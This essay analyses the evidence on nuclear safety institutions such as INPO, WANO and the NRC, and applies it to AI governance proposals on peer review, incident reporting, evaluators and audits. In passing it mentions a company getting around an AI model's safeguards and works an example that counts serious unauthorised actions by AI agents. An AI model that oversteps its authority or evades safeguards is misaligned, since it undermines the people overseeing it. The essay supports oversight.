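Most of the extra output had little to do with malfunctions. From 1999 to 2009, American reactors were shut down on about 9 per cent of days. Refuelling accounted for 73 per cent of that time, other voluntary shutdowns for 24 per cent, and scrams for about 2 per cent. Without any scrams, the average reactor would have run for only about 0.2 per cent more of the year.

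After a sale, a reactor ran for about 14 more days a year. Its shutdowns, which had averaged 21 days, became about six days shorter, though that estimate could be due to chance. The gains were largest in May and November, when many plants refuel. Owners also got permission to run some reactors at higher power, which added almost 2 points. While running, sold reactors operated no closer to full power than the others.

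Owners can also refuel less often by loading fuel that lasts longer. The share of output lost is the length of the refuelling shutdown divided by the time from one refuelling to the next. A 60-day shutdown removes 16 per cent of possible output if it happens every year, 11 per cent if every eighteen months and 8 per cent if every two years. Moving from yearly to eighteen-month refuelling therefore adds 5 points to the capacity factor even if the equipment is no more reliable. Refuelling less often also means fewer restarts. Unplanned outages are most likely soon after a restart, so this could reduce scrams a little.

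### Safety after the sales

Some policymakers feared that the new owners would cut corners, and the owners did cut staff. Employment fell by 18 per cent at the six sold plants that Davis and Wolfram could follow from the late 1990s to 2002, compared with about 6.5 per cent at 24 utility plants.

Hausman (2014) tested the fear in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* by comparing sold and unsold reactors on four measures, allowing for national trends and differences in size and technology. All four measures improved at the sold reactors relative to the unsold ones, but each measure has a weakness.

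| Measure | What it records | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction | A reactor that runs longer has more time to have them |
| Fires | Fires at the plant | They are rare, so chance has a large effect |
| Escalated enforcement | The NRC's more serious penalties | The count depends on how strict inspectors are |
| Worker exposure | Radiation doses to staff | Staff receive much of their dose during shutdowns, so shorter ones lower it |

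Hausman points out that the sold plants had fewer initiating events even though they ran for longer, which makes the result more impressive. The correction for running time is small, though, because a reactor that runs 14 more days a year at the same risk per day would have only about 4 per cent more events. For workers' radiation exposure the bias goes the other way, since a company that refuels faster will report lower doses even if the risk of an accident is unchanged.

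The enforcement measure is also doubtful because regional changes in strictness could distort the comparison between the sold reactors and the others. Most of the sold reactors were in the Northeast and Midwest, while two thirds of the others were in the South. National changes, such as the drop in fines in the late 1990s, cancel out of the comparison.

Hausman describes her estimates as "noisy" because unsafe events are infrequent. Davis and Wolfram's best estimate is that a sale reduced scrams by 30 per cent, but the interval runs from a fall of about 65 per cent to a rise of about 5 per cent. When they plotted scrams per hour of running, the rate fell steadily at both sold and unsold reactors, with little sign that the two groups diverged. Something other than sales was evidently reducing scrams in the 2000s, at least at the unsold reactors.

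To see whether the sold plants were already becoming safer, Hausman tracked the gap between their records and those of unsold plants before and after each sale. This is the right check, but its result can still depend heavily on a few years. Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, repeated her analysis of initiating events after correcting what they considered errors in the data and method. The effect became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant once they left out 2008 and 2009. Hausman responded in a *Comment* published the same year.

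Judging by the sale dates, 2008 and 2009 account for about a quarter of the time that sold reactors had run under new owners by the end of 2009, so leaving those years out makes any estimate less precise. But a firm conclusion should not depend on two years. Hausman's 2011 working paper found that safety "did not deteriorate, and in some cases increased", and the evidence fits that wording better than the published claim that safety improved.

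Hausman argues that owners avoid malfunctions because a long shutdown is so expensive, and the threat of one depends partly on a regulator willing to order it. She does not present the market as a substitute for the NRC, and she warns that the result might not hold if regulation became weaker, or at a plant about to close, whose owner would have little reason to pay for repairs. The law also caps an owner's liability for a catastrophe, so profit alone gives too little reason to prevent one.

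### How closures raise the average

Closing weak plants improves an industry's average even if no plant gets better. Suppose 90 plants run at 80 per cent of capacity and ten run at 50 per cent. The average is

(90 × 80 + 10 × 50) ÷ 100 = 77 per cent

If owners close the ten, the average becomes 80.

The United States had 112 operable reactors in 1990 and 104 at the end of 1998, although up to five new ones had opened. Owners must therefore have closed between 8 and 13. If they closed ten out of 114, and those ten would have run at 50 per cent while the rest averaged 75 (the survivors' figure for the 1990s), the closures would have raised the average by 2.2 points. Even if the ten had produced nothing, closing them would have raised it by only 6.6 points.

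Comparing actual records leads to a similar conclusion. Davis and Wolfram's sample contains only reactors that were still operating in 2000, so closures cannot affect its average.

| | 1970s | 1980s | 1990s | 2000s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving reactors' output, as a share of design capacity | 61% | 61% | 75% | 92% |

The surviving reactors' average capacity factor rose by 31 percentage points between the 1980s and the 2000s. The Energy Information Administration's figures for 1980, 1985 and 1990 imply that the whole fleet averaged about 59 per cent in the 1980s, 2 points below the survivors. By the 2000s the two averages were almost identical, because no reactor had closed since 1998. The fleet's average therefore rose by about 33 points, of which closures account for about 2. This estimate is rough because the two sources define capacity differently, but closures were clearly a minor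 cause of the rise.

Looking only at plants that survived until 2000 probably overstates how much a typical plant of the 1980s would have improved, because owners were more likely to close a weak plant if it failed to improve.

Closures can also improve safety, since a badly run reactor that no longer operates cannot melt down. If the NRC's demands made such a plant too expensive to keep open, the NRC reduced the danger to the public without improving any plant.

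### What the dates rule out

The first plant sale was in July 1999, too late to explain the fall in outage risk up to 1991 or the rise in the fleet's capacity factor to 77.4 per cent by 1995.

Sales can explain part of the later rise. Reactors that had already been sold accounted for about 36 per cent of the industry's reactor-years in 2000–2009. If a sale added 10.2 points, sales raised the surviving reactors' average for that decade by about 3.7 points, roughly a fifth of the 17-point increase since the 1990s. If a sale added only 6 points, the share is about an eighth. Unsold reactors had already reached 87 per cent in 2000, so most of the improvement did not require a change of owner.

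These shares leave out any effect that competition had before the sales or at plants that were not sold. A utility that expected to sell its reactor had a reason to make it look attractive, and utilities that kept their plants may have copied the new owners. Either effect would make the sales look less important than they were.

The incentive schemes of the 1980s are harder to rule out by date, because they spread in the same years as INPO's programmes, when outages were falling fastest. But only some states adopted them, so a researcher could compare outages at reactors inside and outside the schemes to see whether financial incentives were already affecting how plants ran while INPO was establishing itself.

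## Reactor performance in countries with and without an INPO

INPO oversaw every commercial American plant in the 1980s, but most of the world's reactors were in other countries. If INPO was the main reason American plants improved, plants abroad should have improved more slowly until their owners set up a similar organization.

### Who reviewed plants, and when

| Body | Began | Whose plants it reviews |
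|---|---|---|
| INPO | December 1979 | All commercial plants in the United States |
| Review teams from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear agency | Early 1980s | Plants in countries that ask for a visit |
| WANO | May 1989 | Plants of almost every operator in the world |
| Japan Nuclear Safety Institute | November 2012 | Japanese plants |

The ten years between INPO's founding and WANO's are the best period for comparing countries with and without an INPO. Once WANO began sending teams of foreign operators to its members' plants, hardly any country could serve as a comparison group.

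The comparison is not perfect even for those years. Daglish's 1985 article in the IAEA's magazine, *Nuclear plant availability*, describes teams of six to ten experts who were already checking plants' maintenance, operating history and emergency planning. The IAEA had also begun to circulate incident reports from 22 countries.

Countries without an INPO had other ways to share experience between plants. German plant managers met 10 to 12 times a year through an association of power producers. Électricité de France (EDF), the national utility, ran the French plants and could pass lessons from one to another. Comparing countries with and without an INPO therefore tests the effect of INPO's inspections, grades and peer pressure more than the effect of sharing experience.

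### Lost output in six countries

*International Comparison of LWR Performance* (Beckjord, Golay and colleagues, 1987), an MIT study, is the most detailed comparison from the period. It covers 1975–84 and reports separately on boiling water reactors, which make steam in the reactor itself, and pressurised water reactors, which keep the reactor water from boiling and make steam in steam generators.

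The table gives percentages of possible output. Forced losses follow a malfunction or error, scheduled losses are mostly refuelling and maintenance, and regulatory losses come from work or shutdowns that a safety regulator required.

| Country | Reactor type | Capacity factor | Forced losses | Scheduled losses | Regulatory losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switzerland | Pressurised | 85.8 | 2.1 | 11.8 | 0 |
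| Germany | Pressurised | 78.2 | 2.3 | 18.5 | 0.9 |
| France (1982–84 only) | Pressurised | 73.1 | 8.6 | 17.8 | 0 |
| Japan | Pressurised | 63.3 | 2.6 | 34.0 | 0 |
| United States | Pressurised | 60.2 | 12.5 | 16.3 | 10.9 |
| Sweden | Pressurised | 54.4 | 23.9 | 17.4 | 4.4 |
| Switzerland | Boiling | 88.0 | 1.3 | 10.7 | 0 |
| Sweden | Boiling | 71.9 | 12.9 | 14.5 | 0.7 |
| Japan | Boiling | 61.0 | 1.4 | 37.6 | 0 |
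| United States | Boiling | 58.0 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 10.4 |
| Germany | Boiling | 51.1 | 6.5 | 30.7 | 11.3 |

Several countries without an INPO clearly outperformed the United States. The gap is widest in forced losses, which INPO's advice on equipment and training should reduce most directly. American pressurised reactors lost about five times as much output this way as German or Japanese ones.

Some of these averages come from very few reactors. Switzerland had four in the study. Sweden had three pressurised reactors, two of which opened in the 1980s, and faulty steam generators caused much of their lost output. German boiling water reactors did badly because their owners replaced the main cooling pipes, which took more than a year at each plant.

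Forced losses alone also overstate how well Japan's reactors performed. Its pressurised reactors shut for about four months at a time for maintenance, which left fewer faults to appear while they were running. Forced and scheduled losses together came to 36.6 per cent of possible output in Japan and 28.8 per cent in the United States.

### Improvement after 1979

A country's reactors can perform well for reasons unrelated to peer review, so the change in performance after 1979 is better evidence of peer review's effect than the level of performance. The American figures below are averages of the MIT study's yearly results.

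| Pressurised reactors | 1975–79 | 1980–84 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, capacity factor | 52% | About 70% | +18 |
| United States, capacity factor | 64.3% | 57.3% | −7 |
| United States, with regulatory losses added back | 70.9% | 70.9% | 0 |

A difference-in-differences estimate from the first two rows would be a 25-point drop in American output, which the accident at Three Mile Island explains far better than INPO does. American regulatory losses doubled after the accident, and the two reactors at the site, both out of service, account for 3.5 to 5 points of the fleet's lost output in 1979–84.

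Adding back the regulatory losses removes most of that distortion, but American plants still show no improvement, while Japan gained 18 points. Japan had more room to improve, and its industry had begun a joint programme in the mid-1970s. German pressurised reactors also improved, from 68.1 per cent in 1979 to 86.8 per cent in 1982. American boiling water reactors fell from 67.1 per cent in 1979 to 48.3 per cent in 1984.

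Beckjord and colleagues concluded that the American industry had learned less from experience than the industries in the other countries. They believed that INPO was having a "strongly favorable influence" but had probably not had time to affect the results. In their study of 47 plants, David and his co-authors found that American plants were already having fewer unplanned outages in 1980–85. This did not show in the plants' output, partly because each outage lasted longer.

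National figures are hard to compare because countries define and report lost output differently, as Crijns (1987) warned in *Status and trends of nuclear power plant performance data*, an article in the newsletter of the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. Comparing total output avoids most of this problem. The newsletter's 1986 figures for generation and capacity imply capacity factors of 84 per cent in Switzerland, 80 in Sweden, 70 in Japan, 68 in Germany, 61 in France and 55 in the United States.

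Those percentages are slightly too low for countries that opened reactors during the year. Even so, seven years after INPO's founding, the United States was at or near the bottom of the 13 OECD countries with nuclear power. Reactors could evidently perform well without INPO, and INPO did not quickly raise American output to foreign levels. A slower effect is harder to rule out, because American outages fell fastest in 1986–91 and WANO began midway through that period.

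### Why German plants ran more

A companion study, *Disparities in Nuclear Power Plant Performance in the United States* (Hansen and Winje, 1984), compared the 1980–83 performance of 21 American pressurised-water reactors built by Westinghouse with that of five German ones built by Kraftwerk Union.

| Share of possible output lost | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | 13.3% | 6.2% |
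| Scheduled | 20.7% | 15.3% |
| Regulatory | 7.7% | Under 0.1% |
| Cause not assigned | 0 | 1.4% |
| Total | 41.7% | 22.9% |

The 1987 study showed that regulation does not explain two fifths of the gap, although it seems to. German engineers told the MIT researchers that they lost similar amounts of output to safety changes but recorded the losses as scheduled work. German utilities and regulators agreed a timetable, and the utilities made the changes while the reactor was shut for refuelling.

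A better-established part of the gap, 7.4 of the 18.8 points, comes from steam generators and the rest of the reactor cooling system. An inspector can advise a plant on maintaining a steam generator, but a badly corroded one has to be repaired or replaced.

German utilities could also afford better plants. They borrowed at about 8 per cent, compared with 15 per cent in the United States, and their alternative to nuclear power was expensive coal. They paid for more working space around the reactor, which makes maintenance quicker. Kraftwerk Union designed and built the whole plant, ran it at full power before handing it over, and remained liable for two years. American utilities usually divided the work among several firms.

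The first MIT study put forced losses, the output lost to breakdowns, at 6.2 per cent for German plants. The second, which covers more reactors and more years, put them at 2.3 per cent. The size of the gap with the United States is therefore uncertain, but American forced losses were at least twice as high in both studies. Kraftwerk Union paid for the German researchers' part in the 1987 study, which is some reason for caution about its favourable account of German management.

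### What scram counts add

Scrams would be a better measure than output because long refuelling shutdowns and weak demand do not affect them directly. The NEA held a symposium in Tokyo in April 1986 to find out why scram rates differed between OECD countries, and then began collecting scram data regularly.

NEA's *Statistical data on reactor scrams* for 1993 gives each country's scrams per reactor and per 1,000 hours of operation, but its trends begin in 1989, the year WANO was founded. They therefore cannot show whether American scrams fell faster than foreign ones while only the United States had an INPO.

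In 1985 another industry body, the Nuclear Management and Resources Council, committed every American nuclear utility to reducing its scrams, according to *Reducing boiling water reactor scram frequency*. The fall in outages after 1985 may owe something to that commitment as well as to INPO. *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants* reports that scram rates also differed significantly between American plants of similar design and age, so design alone did not determine them.

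Japan had fewer emergency shutdowns, or scrams, than other countries, according to *U.S., European and South Korean Efforts to Raise Nuclear Power Plant Utility* (Nagatomi, Matsuo and Murakami, 2010), a study for the Japanese government. South Korea was aiming for 0.2 shutdowns a year per reactor of its standard design by 2014. The American fleet has averaged 41 scrams a year over the last five full years, or about 0.4 per reactor, according to NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial log that includes manual shutdowns. That is close to the 2007 rate of about 0.5.

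### Designs, owners, inspection laws and demand

Standard designs are a plausible reason why some countries did well without an INPO. Daglish reports an IAEA analysis of 15,300 outages up to 1983 that listed standardisation among the four main influences on performance. Soviet-built reactors of one standard design averaged 77.4 per cent in Czechoslovakia, Finland and Hungary. But the same analysis found the most remarkable improvement in Japan, which had many suppliers and utilities. The four excellent Swiss reactors also came from several designers.

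Standardisation also has the drawback that one fault can affect many reactors. In 2022 EDF shut several of its reactors after finding cracks in similar pipework, and French nuclear output fell to its lowest level in more than thirty years.

A single national operator was not essential either. France had one, but Germany and Japan had many utilities and also improved. Beckjord and colleagues judged that the successful countries all had an industry that shared information quickly and managers who were closely involved in running the plant. Close involvement by managers also distinguished the best American plants from the others. These conclusions come largely from interviews, and people at a successful plant are likely to credit its management.

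Inspection laws affect output by limiting how long a reactor can run between shutdowns. Japan's regulator inspected every reactor once a year, and British licences required a shutdown every two years, according to a 1992 NEA survey.

Age explains little of the American shortfall. In the MIT data, American pressurised reactors did best in their twelfth year, at about 69 per cent, still well below the German average for reactors of all ages.

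Demand matters most in France, where nuclear power supplied so much of the electricity that reactors had to reduce output when customers used less. In 1984 French reactors produced about 75 per cent of their maximum but were available for 81.3 per cent. The MIT study adjusted for this by counting the output that France and Germany lost to weak demand as if they had produced it. Ordinary capacity factors, such as the 1986 figures, do not include this adjustment.

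### The American and South Korean rise

The ranking later reversed. Nagatomi and colleagues wanted to know why Japan, once the leading example of improvement, had fallen so far behind.

| Country | Capacity factor, 2008 | Months of running between refuellings |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 93% | About 17.5 |
| United States | 91% | About 18 |
| Germany | 78% | About 13 |
| France | 76% | About 15 |
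| Japan | 58% | About 13 |

The United States had gained about 36 points since 1986, while Japan had lost about 12. This is the strongest international evidence for American institutions, but it comes from a period when the other countries also had peer review through WANO. According to the study, the American gain came partly from INPO spreading good practice, and also from longer fuel cycles and NRC rules that let plants maintain some safety equipment while running. The sale of plants to profit-seeking owners also contributed.

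South Korea reached the same level with a single nuclear operator and no domestic rivals to inspect it. The company halved its average outage time between 1990 and 2006. It timed each step of a refuelling, compared the times with its own records and those of the Braidwood plant in Illinois, and planned the next shutdown around the best times. An operator can evidently learn from other companies without belonging to a national body like INPO, although South Korea also had help from WANO.

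Japan's short running periods explain only part of the 33-point gap in capacity factor between its reactors and those in the United States. If refuelling shutdowns still lasted four months, running for 18 months between them instead of 13 would cut the time lost from 23.5 to 18.2 per cent, a gain of about 5 points. Germany's reactors ran for no longer between refuellings than Japan's, yet their capacity factor was 20 points higher. The study also did not find that reactor age or type could explain the difference.

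The 2007 earthquake that closed the Kashiwazaki-Kariwa plant explains more of Japan's low capacity factor in 2008. The plant's seven reactors made up about 17 per cent of the country's nuclear capacity. Excluding them, the fleet averaged about 70 per cent that year, which is still low.

Japanese reactors also tended to stay shut longer after a fault. In June 2008 a South Korean reactor, Kori 3, leaked cooling water from a cracked weld. The operator repaired it, checked dozens of similar welds and began restarting the reactor within a week. South Korean rules let an operator restart once the plant is safe, even if it has not finished investigating the root cause. Nagatomi and colleagues thought Japan should consider this approach. Restarting sooner raises output, but we cannot tell from a higher capacity factor whether it is as safe as waiting.

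The gap has not closed since then. Japan shut down all its reactors after Fukushima and has restarted only some of them, and Germany closed its last reactors in 2023.

### What Japan's record said about Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 a huge earthquake struck off Japan's east coast. The three reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down automatically, as designed. Less than an hour later a tsunami flooded the plant and destroyed most of its power supply. Cooling failed, and all three cores melted.

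Eight months earlier, Nagatomi and colleagues had described Japan as having "higher safety technologies and fewer troubles" than other countries. The claim about troubles was reasonable, because Japan's low scram rate was good evidence that equipment rarely failed and crews rarely made serious errors in normal operation. But it was very little evidence of how high a wave could reach the plant or whether the emergency generators would survive it.

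Japan's low capacity factor was not a useful warning either. Using output as a proxy for safety would have placed Japan below the United States and South Korea, but largely because of inspection rules and slow restarts. The reasons for some shutdowns were more informative than the capacity factor. Earthquakes had closed two large plants since 2005. In 2002–03 Tokyo Electric, which owned Fukushima Daiichi, had to shut all its reactors after misreporting their condition. These events raised concerns about natural hazards and the owner's honesty, but they appeared in the statistics only as lost output.

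Japan's lack of meltdowns before 2011 was weak evidence that its reactors were safe. The country had completed roughly 1,500 reactor-years without one, which puts the usual 95 per cent upper limit on the risk at 3 ÷ 1,500, or 0.2 per cent per reactor each year. At that rate, a fleet of 54 reactors would have about one meltdown every nine years. Even this calculation is too optimistic because it treats reactors as independent, and a single tsunami disabled three at Fukushima Daiichi.

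Tokyo Electric belonged to WANO, so membership of a peer review body was not enough to prevent the 2011 Fukushima accident. WANO's reviews had concentrated on how well staff ran a plant, and WANO afterwards extended them to emergency planning and some aspects of design. Experienced operators reviewing a plant can miss a hazard that none of them has faced, particularly if they accept the owner's estimate of the worst flood.

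Japan's nuclear industry set up its own institute modeled on INPO in 2012. Comparing Japan's record before and after that date will not show the institute's effect, because the government replaced the nuclear regulator in the same year and most of the reactors stood idle for years afterwards.

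## What AI governance proposals borrow from these institutions

Many proposals for governing frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems, would copy INPO or the aviation institutions. Japan's nuclear industry copied INPO after its worst accident, but these proposals would do so before AI has had a comparable disaster. They often assume that the originals worked. The Centre for Future Generations' *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, for example, examines the frameworks that "have made safety-critical technologies like nuclear energy and aviation so safe".

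### The case for voluntary consortia

In *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance*, Simpson, Ortega and Trager (2025) draw four lessons each from voluntary safety measures in aviation and nuclear power. They use these lessons to make five recommendations for AI consortia, such as the Frontier Model Forum, and two for national regulators. They argue that voluntary bodies can use companies' expertise without burdening them excessively, and that industry consortia "have been key to improving safety outcomes" in both older industries.

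That last claim is causal. The paper relies on five kinds of evidence, which differ in how much they can say about cause.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Why it falls short of showing cause |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory documents | What the rules required, and when | Operators may have acted earlier, later or not at all |
| Expert assessments | How informed people explain the gain | Experts see the same trend as everyone else |
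| Industry reports | What a consortium did | The authors often belong to the industry that claims the credit |
| Incident statistics | Whether safety improved afterwards | Other changes may have caused the improvement |
| Case histories | How a consortium influenced one operator | The case may be unusual |

Measuring how much a consortium affected safety requires incident statistics and a credible comparison group. No such group exists for American nuclear plants, and American airlines did not clearly improve faster than the rest of the world after their joint safety team began work. The evidence supports only the weaker claim that safety improved after the consortia formed and that they plausibly contributed. Case histories can still provide good advice on how to run a consortium.

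### An INPO for AI

In the Los Angeles Times' *There's precedent for regulating AI. Look to nuclear power* (2026), David Victor proposes peer review for AI companies. Victor, a public policy professor who sits on INPO's advisory board, says INPO made nuclear plants safer and more profitable, but he does not estimate either effect. In *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* (October 2026), Bhardwaj also presents the nuclear industry as a blueprint. He calls AI companies hostages of one another, since one company's recklessness can push the others to follow.

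*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) calls the nuclear industry "an unusually effective case of industry self-regulation" and stresses INPO's link to the industry's mutual insurer. It says INPO got a plant owner's two top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC. If the plant was Peach Bottom, this overstates INPO's power, because the NRC had already closed the plant and a company executive, not INPO, passed on the damaging letter.

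The effect these proposals cite is only partly established. Unplanned outages fell by about half in the decade after INPO opened, but no study separates INPO's contribution from the NRC's, and several countries without an equivalent of INPO had more reliable plants.

The largest AI companies are considering a different model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokers. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a similar body, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wants a body funded mostly by industry to test the most powerful systems before release.

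Bodies like FINRA write binding rules, which the government can approve or change. Lawfare recommends this arrangement for AI and notes that every major frontier company except xAI already belongs to the Frontier Model Forum. Government backing would help with a weakness of purely voluntary schemes, which *Beyond Training* (2026) says create "a floor that binds only the signatories". But Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, has accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety.

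AI companies also have a track record on voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they made in 2023. The average score was 52 per cent, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83 per cent. On protecting model weights, the files that would let a thief run a model, the average was 17 per cent and 11 companies scored zero, so the other five averaged about 54 per cent.

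These scores measure what companies disclosed, so a company with excellent but secret security would score zero. Low scores are therefore stronger evidence that outsiders could not verify the promises than that companies broke them. INPO's reviewers could check for themselves because they spent two weeks inside each plant.

### Confidential reporting for AI

The World Economic Forum's *How can the aviation industry make AI safer?* (2022) proposed a confidential database where AI professionals could raise concerns, and a separate one for users. CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, by a private pilot, compares AI's emerging reporting system with NASA's system for aviation. The pilot once flew through the edge of restricted airspace because another radio call had blocked part of an instruction to stay clear, and he reported the mistake to NASA. He argues that confidential reports on AI must also lead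 to public lessons.

There is good evidence from aviation that people report more to a body that cannot punish them, but none that confidential reporting lowered accident rates. Regulators may also fail to act on the reports they collect, as the FAA did before the Washington collision.

Other proposals would make reporting compulsory. *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes a legal duty to report incidents after a system's release. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would require developers to report safety incidents to a government that could investigate them and halt their work. That government would be in the same position as the FAA in 1975, when pilots would not admit their mistakes to the agency that licensed them.

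Aviation has both mandatory and voluntary reporting systems. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) cites the European law that requires reports of certain aviation events. AI regulators could likewise require reports of serious harm and let a separate body, with no power to punish, collect confidential reports of near misses. A legal duty to report works best for events that a company cannot easily hide, while near misses often come to light only if an employee chooses to describe them.

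An article published by the University of North Dakota (2025) and Gizmodo makes a related proposal for a joint body, modeled on the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, that would look for patterns across AI companies. The team's method is well documented, but its contribution to the fall in American aviation fatality risk is not.

### Evaluators inside companies and auditors from outside

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "embedded evaluators" inside AI companies to make sure people understand the risks. Victor compares the evaluators' role to INPO's but thinks they would not be independent enough. ARI proposes a permanent government team for each developer, modelled on the Federal Reserve's supervision of the largest banks.

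The closest nuclear precedent is the NRC's resident inspectors. Nobody has measured their effect, and doing so would be hard because every plant has them. Being on site is evidently not enough, since Davis-Besse had a resident inspector while its reactor lid corroded.

The Peach Bottom case is an even closer parallel to evaluators whom a company invites in. Outside engineers hired by the company told managers that operators were sleeping on duty, without result. When the engineers told the NRC, it closed the plant. Embedded evaluators would therefore need the right to report problems, without the company's permission, to someone who can stop the work.

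Proposals for external audit raise a similar question about who pays the auditor. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, provides for private auditors called independent verification organisations. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) warns that these auditors could become rubber stamps because the companies they audit would pay them. He also objects that the bill does not require anyone to decide whether to block a model before it is released.

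Sexton cites the government's checks on cars, medicines and nuclear technology as precedents. IATA's airline registry is a closer precedent for private audit, but the lower accident rate of registered airlines does not show how much the audit itself improved safety.

### Conditions that AI may lack

INPO could rely on the NRC's power to close a plant. The American government has shown it can also stop an AI model. On 12 June 2026, it issued an export control directive that effectively suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. According to Sexton, officials acted after another company found a way around the model's safeguards, not after a systematic evaluation, and later lifted the restrictions without explaining why. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the government, has a budget of $15 million, and Sexton wants it to have at least $100 million a year.

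Victor thinks the government has lost its ability to intervene credibly, which seems inconsistent with the Fable 5 directive. But the threat of intervention has to be predictable to support peer review. A nuclear company knew that fixing the faults its peers found would help it satisfy the NRC. An AI company has much less reason to act on a reviewer's advice if the government might suspend its model anyway, or might leave a rival's equally risky model alone.

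AI companies share some of the risk from each other's accidents. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that one AI disaster would damage the whole industry's reputation, as Three Mile Island did for nuclear power. Nuclear plant owners were also linked financially through their mutual insurer, and that link probably mattered more than their small liability for each other's accidents.

AI companies also compete more directly than the regulated utilities of 1979 did. A utility that shut its reactor for repairs did not usually lose customers to a plant in the next state, but an AI company that delays a model may lose customers to a rival. Competition also makes it harder to borrow reviewers. Two thirds of an INPO team came from other companies, but Victor expects AI companies to be reluctant to lend key staff or expose their secrets, so he would hire engineers permanently instead.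 That is workable, but it gives up some features of INPO's peer review, such as visitors taking good ideas back to their own plants.

Airlines and reactors repeat much the same operations for decades. Sexton notes that new AI models appear every few months, and *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* calls audits before release "a moving target" for this reason. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) adds that new abilities may emerge after release and cause unanticipated kinds of incident. A lesson from one model may not apply to the next. But a widely used AI system handles far more tasks in a day than the world's airlines make flights, so common failures should be much easier to count.

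AI governance proposals are weakest on agreed outcome measures. ICAO, IATA and Boeing count accidents differently, but each publishes its definition and the number of flights. The Future Society (2026) found that definitions of AI incidents are inconsistent and that people detect incidents too late. Shaffer Shane's *AI incident reporting* cites more than 10,000 incidents news outlets have recorded since 2014. Nobody can turn that total into a rate without knowing how much people used the systems.

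### Copying a design whose effect is unknown

A precedent can be worth copying even if nobody has measured its effect. Hatz (2025) makes a related argument in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, which reviews 43 works that draw nuclear lessons for AI, many of them about weapons and treaties. Critics of the analogy object that AI is general-purpose, digital and hard to detect, and that its future course is uncertain. Hatz replies that a precedent does not have to be closely similar to be useful. It can provide concepts, warn against approaches that failed, and make ambitious proposals thinkable. Learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI is also useful.

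Her argument is about differences between the industries, but it also partly answers the objection that the institutions' effects on safety have not been measured. Some design features are supported by evidence other than accident rates. For example, pilots were willing to report mistakes to NASA but not to the FAA. Anyone who wants employees to admit mistakes can learn from that without knowing whether NASA's system reduced crashes. Founding an AI body would also be sensible if it cost little and the possible harm from AI were large.

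The argument is much weaker when a borrowed institution would replace another safeguard. If Congress accepted an industry body instead of government examiners, it would be relying on that body to reduce risk at least as much as the examiners would. CSET's *AI Governance at the Frontier* recommends asking whether any proposal's mechanisms would achieve its aims. That can't be determined from a precedent whose effect on safety hasn't been measured, so new institutions need to collect their own evidence.

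### What AI institutions could record from the start

A new institution should start counting incidents before it begins its other work, so that researchers can compare later counts with an earlier trend. The best data on airline crew training lack such a trend. Each record should give the date the incident happened and the date it was discovered. Otherwise, old incidents discovered late would look like the new institution's failures. When definitions change, the institution should publish counts under both the old and new definitions for a few years.

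A useful count also needs exposure, such as the number of tasks an AI system carried out, and a way to find incidents that nobody reported. Examiners could read a random sample of system logs, with protections for users' privacy. Suppose a company's AI agents carry out 10 million tasks a month, and examiners find 12 serious unauthorised actions in a random 20,000. The estimated total is

12 ÷ 20,000 × 10,000,000 = 6,000

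If employees reported 300 such actions that month, they reported about 5 per cent of them, with a margin of error from about 3 to 10 per cent. If reports later doubled while the sampled rate stayed the same, employees would probably have become more willing to report, rather than the danger having increased.

Starting an institution at different companies at different times would provide a comparison group. Choosing the order by lottery would prevent the most careful companies from all going first, and would account for regression to the mean if the institution followed a series of bad incidents. But there are few frontier companies. The table shows how likely it is that every company in the early half would improve more than every company in the late half even if the institution had no effect.

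| Companies | Ways to choose the early half | Chance of a perfect result by luck |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 17% |
| 6 | 20 | 5% |
| 8 | 70 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 252 | 0.4% |

Even a perfect result from four companies would be weak evidence, however many incidents each one recorded. Introducing the institution separately for each type of risk would provide more units to randomise. ARI lists five types: biological, nuclear and similar weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Six companies with five types of risk each would provide 30 units, although lessons would spread between units in the same company and make the effect look smaller. Start dates should also not coincide with the launch of a new model, because the launch itself could change the incident rate.

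ARI's plan for handing some examinations to private auditors would create useful comparisons almost by accident. In its second phase, the government and a private auditor would both examine each developer for each type of risk. Their overlap gives an estimate of what both missed, by the method biologists use to count animals they cannot all catch. If the government finds 40 problems, the auditor finds 30 and 20 are the same, the estimated total is

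40 × 30 ÷ 20 = 60

They found 50 different problems between them, so about 10 remain. The true number is probably higher if both rely on the same assumptions, as INPO and the NRC did about leaks at Davis-Besse.

In the third phase, the developer would choose one auditor and the government would assign another. This would directly test Sexton's worry about rubber stamps, because both auditors would examine the same developer for the same risk. With five developers and five types of risk, each round would have 25 pairs of audits. If assigned auditors found an average of four serious problems per audit and chosen auditors found three, one round would detect the difference about half the time and two rounds about three quarters of the time.

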